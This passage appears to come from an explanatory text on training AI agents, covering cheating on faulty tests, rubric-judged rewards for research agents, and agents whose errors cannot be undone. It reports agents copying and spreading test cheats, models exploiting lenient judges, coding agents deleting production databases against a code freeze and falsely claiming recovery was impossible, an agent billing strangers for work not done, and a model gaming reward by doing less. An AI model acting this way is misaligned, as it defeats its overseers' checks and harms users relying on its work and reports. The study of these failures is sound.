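Vaid considers whether agents treat the record as permission or simply learn from it a method that works. Experiments that changed only the label support the first explanation, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when the acceptance was labeled as reversed by an audit. But the remaining 68% suggests that the method matters too.

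In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then read the record still cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. The 34% rate is still far below 94%, so Vaid's description of rejection as offering little protection seems too strong.

Cheating carried over from one problem to the next within a conversation. Of the agents that had found an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% also cheated on the next, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had an empty record both times. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect came from the conversation itself.

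Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could read the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the round after it first cheated to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

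The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other research in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The models' parameters stayed fixed in all these experiments, so the agents were copying what they had just read. In training, a faulty test of this kind could make the habit permanent. If 63 of 64 attempts are honest and fail, while one cheats and passes, the average reward is 1/64. The GRPO formula then gives the cheating attempt an advantage of about 7.9, three times what each success received in the earlier example with eight successes. Each honest attempt gets about −0.13, including any that correctly reported the fault.

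## How research agents are rewarded when no program can check the work

A program can test a software patch by running it, but it can't test a report that way. Developers of research agents, which search the web and write up what they find, instead train the agents on questions with one short answer and have language models grade reports against lists of criteria. Short answers give a fairly reliable reward but cover only part of the job. Model graders can cover the whole job, but agents learn to exploit them.

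OpenAI made research agents well known in February 2025 with deep research, which spends 5 to 30 minutes on a request and returns a report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces such an agent's actions to searching the web, opening a page and stopping. It distinguishes deep search, where the difficulty is finding a rare fact, from deep research, where the agent must reconcile many sources and organise them into an argument.

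### Hard to find, easy to confirm

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a deep search question: who was the architect of the house where the author of *The Catcher in the Rye* lived for decades? An agent may need many searches to identify the author, find the right house and then find its architect. Anyone who already knows the architect's name can check the agent's answer quickly.

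Jason Wei, who helped build deep research at OpenAI, drew a general rule from such cases in 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable to the extent that:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of the check closely tracks real quality
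- solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

Wei's list overlaps with Karpathy's three requirements for practice, but it concerns only scoring and leaves out whether an attempt can start afresh.

Preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition and a good set of tests does for code. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which somebody can invent in a moment but which takes years to test. Wei's other example is an essay, which may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a research report is much like an essay in this respect.

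The rule is plausible, but Wei's evidence for it is weaker than the word "law" suggests. He observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that nearly all popular ones were easy to verify. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark is unlikely to become popular, so there are few such tasks to compare. Easy checking also doesn't guarantee that AI will master a task, as the learned programs' losses at NetHack showed.

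Formal proof is the extreme case of an easily verified task. A mathematician or a model writes a statement and its proof in a precise computer language, and a proof checker such as Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Persuasive wording doesn't help, and a proof with one bad step fails. The reward is as exact and as sparse as the result of a game of Go.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from this reward by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements that a model had translated from ordinary mathematics. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Even a mistranslated statement gave it valid practice, because the checker could still verify a proof or disproof of the statement as written. But a checker can't verify that a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Nobody knows how to write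 a formal statement of what makes a report good, so a proof checker can't grade reports.

### Training the whole search

Before he joined OpenAI's deep research team, Josh Tobin worked at a startup that built agents as a graph of steps, with language models making decisions at some of them. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, he says this produced prototypes quickly but broke down in real use, because the developers could not foresee every situation and nobody had trained the models for the decisions they had to make. OpenAI instead trained a version of o3 end to end on browsing tasks, so the model itself decides what to look for next.

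Tobin and his colleague Isa Fulford would reduce the hand-written logic, f in the formula a = f(π_θ), but not remove it. Fulford thinks a fixed workflow makes sense for a predictable task, and Tobin would put firm rules in code, such as a ban on touching a certain database.

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports that deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 3,000 expert-level questions with short or multiple-choice answers. OpenAI's earlier o1 scored 9.1%, but it was a different model and had no browser, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of training.

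Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) that training raised its agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.6% to 26.9%, and attributes the gain almost entirely to end-to-end reinforcement learning. If the starting model took the exam without search tools, some of the gain came from the tools. The trained agent takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task and explores more than 200 web addresses.

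Kimi-Researcher earns an outcome reward r for a correct answer. In a successful attempt of T steps, step i receives

r × γ^(T − i),

where γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.95 and r = 1, the first step of a 10-step success earns 0.63 and the first step of a 30-step success earns 0.23. This favours searches that get to the answer quickly. Moonshot AI argues that workflows, by contrast, are tied to particular model versions and need frequent repairs. Its own agent still relies on one piece of scaffold, a program that discards unneeded documents. Without it, an agent can run out of room for text within 10 rounds, and with it an attempt can last more than 50.

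The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba created the checkable questions and stable training environment that web research lacks. Research-level questions with known answers are rare, so a program links facts from the web into a network, picks out part of it, writes a question and makes it vaguer. Because the program starts from the answer, replies are easy to check. The team ran quick experiments on an offline copy of Wikipedia and did the final training on the live web, where stored results, retries and backup search services kept search engine failures from looking like the agent's mistakes.

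The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. As with coding agents, the team removed questions that the model always or never solved and replaced them as the model improved. The finished agent scored 32.9% on Humanity's Last Exam and 43.4% on BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of hard-to-find facts. OpenAI's deep research scored 51.5% on BrowseComp. The team concluded that good data and a stable environment mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm.

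The team also cites Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* as its reason for using a very simple scaffold. Yet it raised the agent's BrowseComp score to 58.3% with a hand-designed "heavy mode", which uses more computation by running several copies of the agent on a question in parallel and having another model combine their findings.

### From a rubric to a reward

A report can be well sourced but ignore contradictory evidence, or cover everything but be impossible to follow. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) concludes that a single reliable verifier is rarely possible, partly because the qualities that matter change from one request to the next. Developers therefore judge each report against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that request.

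According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a reasoning model graded the agent's training tasks from the start, and these ranged from questions with known answers to open-ended requests with rubrics. This weakens Noam Brown's use of deep research as proof that models can excel without an easily verifiable measure of success, because the agent did train on a measure, though an imperfect one.

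Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical formula. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. A judge model sets g_k to 1 if the criterion holds for the report and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = [Σ_(w_k>0) w_k g_k + Σ_(w_k<0) |w_k| (1 − g_k)] / Σ_k |w_k|.

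A report earns a criterion's weight by doing something desirable or avoiding something undesirable. Its score is the total weight it earns divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a city council asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and a transport expert writes five criteria for grading the report.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the purchase price of both kinds of bus | 3 | holds | holds |
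| Compares running costs over the life of a bus | 4 | holds | holds |
| Discusses range in cold weather | 2 | does not hold | holds |
| Cites a source for every cost figure | 3 | holds | holds |
| Makes a recommendation without mentioning uncertainty | −3 | does not hold | does not hold |

Report A scores (3 + 4 + 0 + 3 + 3) / 15, or 0.87, and Report B scores 1. But suppose Report B is 60 pages long and takes its running costs from a manufacturer's brochure that leaves out replacement batteries. Its recommendation is wrong, and the council could lose a lot of money by following it. The judge has applied every criterion correctly, but training would still push the model towards reports like Report B. The expert could add a criterion about batteries, but only after thinking of the problem.

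Experts are also expensive, so many developers have models write the rubrics. Xie and colleagues generated about 8,000 tasks this way, each with a tree-shaped rubric in which broad requirements branch into narrower ones, down to single points that a judge or program can check. For open-ended reports, the judge also grades a reference report on the same criteria. If the new report gets J and the reference gets J_ref, the score is J / (J + J_ref), so a score above 0.5 means the new report beat the reference.

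In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) change the rubric during training. At each step, a model reads the agent's latest attempts and the pages it found, then writes new criteria. Some criteria reward useful facts found in an attempt, and others penalise tricks such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate. The system keeps the criteria on which the attempts differ most, since a criterion that every attempt meets doesn't help distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

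This training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four long-answer benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's deep research. The benchmarks also use rubrics, but people wrote or checked them, so the model did more than adapt to the criteria it trained on. The result shows that the model got better at satisfying rubrics in general. It is weaker evidence that readers would find the reports more useful.

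### How well model judges agree with experts

Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges on medical and scientific answers, using a panel of three strong models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as the reference. Measured against human experts, the three models scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages how accurately a judge identifies criteria that are met and criteria that are not. Experts agree with one another about as often. Even the best judges disagree with an expert fairly often, partly because these tasks lack agreement about what is good, the first property on Wei's list.

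Running three such models on every training attempt would be expensive, so developers often use a cheaper judge. The table shows how often single judges agreed with the panel, and what share of all criteria they credited but the panel did not.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
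| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Criteria wrongly marked as met matter most for training because they reward the model for work it has not done. These errors directly affect the reward, whereas BLEU's flaws seldom affected training this way because translation networks were seldom trained on BLEU scores.

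### How models exploit their judges

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to credit the model with meeting. The share of these that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

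Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, when it implied a claim but never stated it, and when it covered the right general topic but not the specific point.

A better judge did not solve the problem of Report B. After training with the stronger judge in medicine, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, while less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

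These were answers from a small model, not long reports, and the rubrics were machine-written. The judges that graded without rubrics were also language models, so human readers might have been less critical of the trained model. But the same pattern appeared with HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested exploitation more directly by planting a bias in the judge. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer showed a chosen habit, such as praising itself. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments. Training on health questions raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 with the ordinary judge, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

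The model learned to exploit some of the grader's biases within 70 training steps and others only after more than 400. It learned sooner when the habit a bias rewarded already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training then reinforced the habit along with the good work. This makes biases toward the most natural-looking habits the hardest to catch early.

Developers have several partial defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's score with that of a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge were simply too generous by a constant amount, the gap between the scores would stay the same, so a growing gap is a sign that the model is exploiting the training score. The method also leaves out some criteria at random at every step, so that the model never practises against the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty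 criteria before training begins.

*SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge during training. Instead, a program groups similar steps in a model's reasoning and rewards reasoning in which the groups are closely connected. This improved a small model's results on open-ended requests by about 30% relative to its starting point. However, well-organised reasoning can still lead to a false conclusion, and this reward would not discourage that.

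### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

If practice on checkable questions also made agents better at writing reports, developers would need rubrics much less. Fulford gives some support for this idea in Sequoia Capital's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, where she says that before deep research, her team had seen training on mathematics, science and coding improve models in other domains. But the team then trained deep research directly on browsing and report writing, so we can't tell from the finished product how much carried over.

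*AgenticRag-R1* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter agent, trained by reinforcement learning to search and answer questions, on a benchmark of research reports. The agent's reports scored 43.6 for quality, compared with 42.2 for a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. The trained agent's citation accuracy was 32.3%, compared with 23.8% for the standard agent. Skill at finding and citing sources seems to have carried over better than skill at writing.

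Shao and colleagues say that training on short answers does not extend to realistic long ones, but their own results only partly support this.

| System | Main training for research | Average on four long-answer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7 billion parameters | short answers | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | none | 31.9 |
| WebExplorer, 8 billion | short answers | 44.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion | short answers | 50.0 |
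| DR Tulu, 8 billion, before reinforcement learning | imitation of GPT-5 on short and long answers | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu, 8 billion, after reinforcement learning | the same, then rubrics on long answers | 65.6 |

WebExplorer and DR Tulu both started from Qwen3-8B. WebExplorer, trained for short answers, scored 12.5 points above that model, while DR Tulu, trained for long answers, scored 33.7 points above it. By these scores, a little over a third of the possible gain carried over from short-answer training. The share may be higher, because the short-answer agents did not give citations and automatically got zero for them on one benchmark. The estimate is rough because the two projects also used different search tools and different examples to imitate.

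*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) suggests what agents may not learn from short-answer questions. A team at the phone maker OPPO examined about 1,000 reports from existing agents. The agents mostly understood the task but struggled to combine evidence, verify it and adjust their plans. A question about one architect gives little practice at this, since the agent can stop once it has found the name and never has to decide which of two conflicting studies deserves more weight.

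Checkable tasks may also help indirectly, by improving the judge. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, the judge for open-ended work keeps training on the model's latest attempts at tasks with verifiable answers, so that it keeps up as the model changes. This assumes that getting better at detecting wrong answers in mathematics also makes the judge better at detecting bad reports. Even if it does, the judge would still give Report B full marks unless the rubric mentioned the batteries.

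## What happens when an agent's errors cannot be undone

A city council can check an agent's report on electric buses before buying any, but if the agent places the order itself, a mistake costs money at once. Systems in the earlier fields seldom acted on their own output. Someone dictating a letter can correct a wrong word, and a Go program that blunders loses only the game. A misheard word in one recording also doesn't affect the next recording, whereas an agent's error changes the situation it has to keep working in.

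Restarts and simulated workplaces make an agent's errors harmless in training, but an agent in use acts on real accounts, files and people. It can learn some things, such as how customers react to a price, only from the real world, where its mistakes have consequences.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 200 steps. If any error ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the agent instead notices every error immediately and can undo it, each step takes 1/0.99 tries on average, so the task takes about 202 tries and always succeeds. Counting each undo as a step raises the total to about 204.

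| Reliability per step | Chance of 200 steps without an error | Average steps if the agent notices and undoes every error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% | 211 |
| 99% | 13% | 202 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 200.2 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 200.02 |

Being able to undo errors is therefore worth more to the 99% agent than making a tenth as many of them.

The calculation assumes that the agent detects errors reliably and immediately. If it finds out only at the end and has to start over, it needs about 7.5 full runs, or 1,500 steps. Checking every 20 steps and returning to the last good point brings this down to about 245. Some errors will also slip through. If u is the share of errors that the agent either misses or can't undo, the chance of success is

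[0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01u)]²⁰⁰.

With u at 10% the agent succeeds 82% of the time, and with u at 50% only 37%.

The other assumption, that errors are independent, is less realistic. An agent that misreads an instruction will probably misread it again after going back, so undoing the step doesn't help. But if errors cluster in certain runs, the share of flawless runs is higher than 13%.

Real agents depart far from this simple model, as METR's time horizons show. In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would complete half of the tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, and 80% of those that take 27 minutes. If its errors had been independent and occurred at a constant rate, it would have completed 80% of tasks that take about 93 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 evidently failed some short tasks and completed some long ones for reasons that had little to do with the number of steps.

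### Succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds on a single attempt. A shop that lets an agent handle refunds also needs to know whether it will handle the same request correctly every time. τ-bench, which simulates shop and airline customers, introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task. If the agent completes task i with probability p_i, pass^k is the average of p_i^k over all tasks.

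In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. The second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸) if every task had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if the agent always solved the same tasks. The actual result lies between these, so GPT-4o handled some tasks reliably, but on many others the customer's outcome depended on luck.

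Accuracy has risen a great deal since then, but consistency seems to have risen more slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which for them includes getting the same result on repeated runs. Their tests predate the strongest models of late 2026.

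### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to live data during development, and it ran destructive commands after some queries came back empty.

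The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin wrote in a post, reproduced by LatestLY, that he tried one anyway and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. So the deletion was reversible, but a user who believed the agent would have treated the data as lost.

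In April 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and a single command to the hosting company Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had been working in staging, a test copy of the system, and guessed what a command would do without checking. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the agent. The agent's access token had broad permissions, the backups sat on the same storage volume as the live data, and Railway deleted both without asking for confirmation.

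The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway's chief executive helped restore data, but ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) put the full reconstruction at several weeks.

A few weeks before the PocketOS deletion, Claude Code removed the servers, database and backups of DataTalks.Club, an online teaching community, during a server migration. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) lists the data as lost, but the founder says Amazon's support staff found a remaining snapshot and restored the database about a day later.

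Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent had the access to violate it. A surviving copy of the data limited the damage in all three cases. Data is unusually easy to protect this way, but PocketOS's customers could not get back 30 hours of car rentals.

Three well-known cases don't show how often agents do this, because nobody publishes the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

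### A shop with real money

A badly run shop slowly loses money that restoring a backup cannot recover. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, put a model in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge.

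The shop lacked most of the features that make games good for training. Losses from a price set below cost build up over weeks, and a month of trading produces one final balance. A training method that compares eight attempts would need eight such shops, each with its own customers. Andon Labs had built a simulated vending business, but the simulation could not reproduce Anthropic's employees, who talked the agent into discounts and started a trend of ordering tungsten cubes.

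Claudius lost money. It bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The project kept notes for the agent but did not train it on the results, so a costly mistake did not reliably change what it did next.

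In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* (2025), the business largely stopped having weeks with a loss and grew to three cities. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It could always see what an item had cost, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic considers these fixed procedures among the most useful changes. But newer models, better tools and stricter instructions arrived together, and customers were also tiring of asking for discounts, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

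Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but this agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that the second agent ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A second copy of a model may therefore be a poor check on the first.

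By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that people could run the vending machine much better than the AI agent did. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his view and describes a trial with about 25 *Fortune* journalists. The agent refused requests for firearms and a forged letter of authority, but when it had to handle dozens of orders at once, it recorded items as bought when they were not, then ordered everything the night before the event.

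Andon Labs' larger businesses have done worse. In about a month, its Stockholm café, run by a Gemini model, spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales. Some of the spending was for set-up, but the agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a staff member who says the agent forgets old orders once they no longer fit in its working memory. Andon Labs' San Francisco store, run by a Claude model, had $60,000 left of $100,000 after five months, according to a newspaper report quoted in *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026). The same agent fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. The dismissal may have been fair, but a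 manager can't reverse it by restoring a checkpoint.

#### The simulated business and the real one

Models make steady profits in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 to run a vending machine for a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

In late November 2026, three newer models each started five real businesses with no human help for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

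| Model | Sales in five businesses | Average result | Best and worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 | −$18 and −$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 | −$95 and −$503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 | −$130 and −$311 |

All 15 businesses lost money. The comparison with the simulation is unfair in one respect, because few new companies run by people would make a profit in three days either. Astra ranked first by spending little and selling nothing. Training agents on this score would therefore reward doing nothing, at least until some agent found a profitable business by chance.

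Andon Labs also banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, which kept most mistakes small and reversible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test in which seven agents each got $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. After email providers blocked the agent running Qwen 3.8, it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices but couldn't unsend the emails.

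### Sandboxes and undo tools

Developers guard against irreversible errors in several ways, and the simplest is to keep the agent away from anything it could damage. A sandbox, such as the containers in which coding agents train, isolates the agent from the rest of the system. According to Fortune (2025), after Lemkin's case Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollbacks and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

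A sandbox can also reduce how often an agent needs a person's attention. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining Claude Code to approved folders and network addresses cut its requests for permission by 84% in the company's own use. But somebody still has to move the finished work into the real system, where the sandbox gives no protection. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that models being trained in a sandbox can sometimes tell it from a real environment and behave differently in it.

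Undo tools let the agent work on the real system while keeping earlier states that can be restored. Replit saves checkpoints that include the code, the files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases. Copying a large database at every checkpoint would be slow and expensive, so Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, keeps a history of changes for a set period. To restore a database to its state at noon on Tuesday, for example, Neon creates a branch that points to the data as it stood then and stores only later changes. The user can look at the old version before restoring it, without changing the live one.

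This means undoing takes little storage, but it can still erase the user's recent work. If a car rental firm restores its database to noon, it loses the bookings customers made at one o'clock, and those customers still have their confirmation emails. Undo tools also work only if somebody notices the error within the period the history covers. Lemkin's recovery is good evidence that a rollback can work, but the PocketOS deletion also erased the backups.

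### Asking a person first

When an action can't be undone, developers can make the agent ask first. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius could search for suppliers but couldn't pay them, so a person checked every purchase. This works even if the agent forgets its instructions, because the barrier is in the payment system.

Approving an agent's steps takes human time. A person who spends ten seconds on each of 200 steps gives the task 33 minutes of attention, but this falls to under two minutes if the agent asks only about the ten steps that would be hard to reverse. Somebody then has to identify those steps in advance, and some can be missed. The system that carried out the PocketOS agent's command did not treat it as dangerous.

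People also stop reading the requests they are asked to approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but someone who has already approved fifty is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Anthropic introduced a model to screen actions instead. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which users would hardly notice, but missed 17% of a set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. That miss rate is too high for protecting a company's only database. In the formula above, though, such a check would raise the 99% agent's chance of finishing 200 steps from 13% to about 71%, if it caught ordinary errors at the same rate.

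### Learning from users

Cursor trains its models on what real users do with their output. It began with Tab, a model that suggests the next piece of code while a programmer types. The reward depends on whether the programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and ignored fewer, because the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

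Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, extend this to Composer, an agent that edits whole files. In about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens of usage data, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for obvious faults and releases it. The method avoids simulated users, which Jackson and colleagues say are much harder to build than simulated computers. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and waiting time fell by 10.3%.

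These are modest gains on top of a model that had already trained in simulated environments. The signal is noisy, so each update needs many users, and some of them get the worse version. Composer also found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor at first threw out attempts with an invalid tool call, and the model learned to make one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Without a fix, it would have edited less and less. When mistakes reduce reward and inaction doesn't, an agent can score better by doing less, which is also how Astra came first among the 15 businesses.

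Cursor can train this way because its users' work is reversible. A programmer sees most edits within the hour, rejects the bad ones and can later undo others with version control. A company that let an agent learn by trial and error on real payments or dismissals would have to accept the failures as part of training. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents work alone for longer, but also clearer because the user will judge a finished result.

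### Driving

Learning has advanced in driving even though nobody can undo a crash. Developers had recordings of what the cameras saw and what the human driver did. As in NetHack, such recordings offer few examples of recovering from a mistake. In 2016 NVIDIA addressed this by mounting extra cameras to the left and right on a car. Their pictures showed the road as it would look if the car had drifted, and a program added the steering needed to return, so the network could learn to recover without any car leaving its lane. Other developers replay recorded scenes in simulators and change what the traffic does. On real roads, companies kept a safety driver behind the wheel and removed that person one area at a time, and a car can often slow down or stop when its software is uncertain. Waymo, whose cars combine learned models with separately designed safeguards, reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million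 miles without a human driver they had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo could make that comparison because police and insurers have counted human crashes for decades. Few companies know how often their own staff delete the wrong records or bill the wrong customer, so most have no such standard for an agent to meet.
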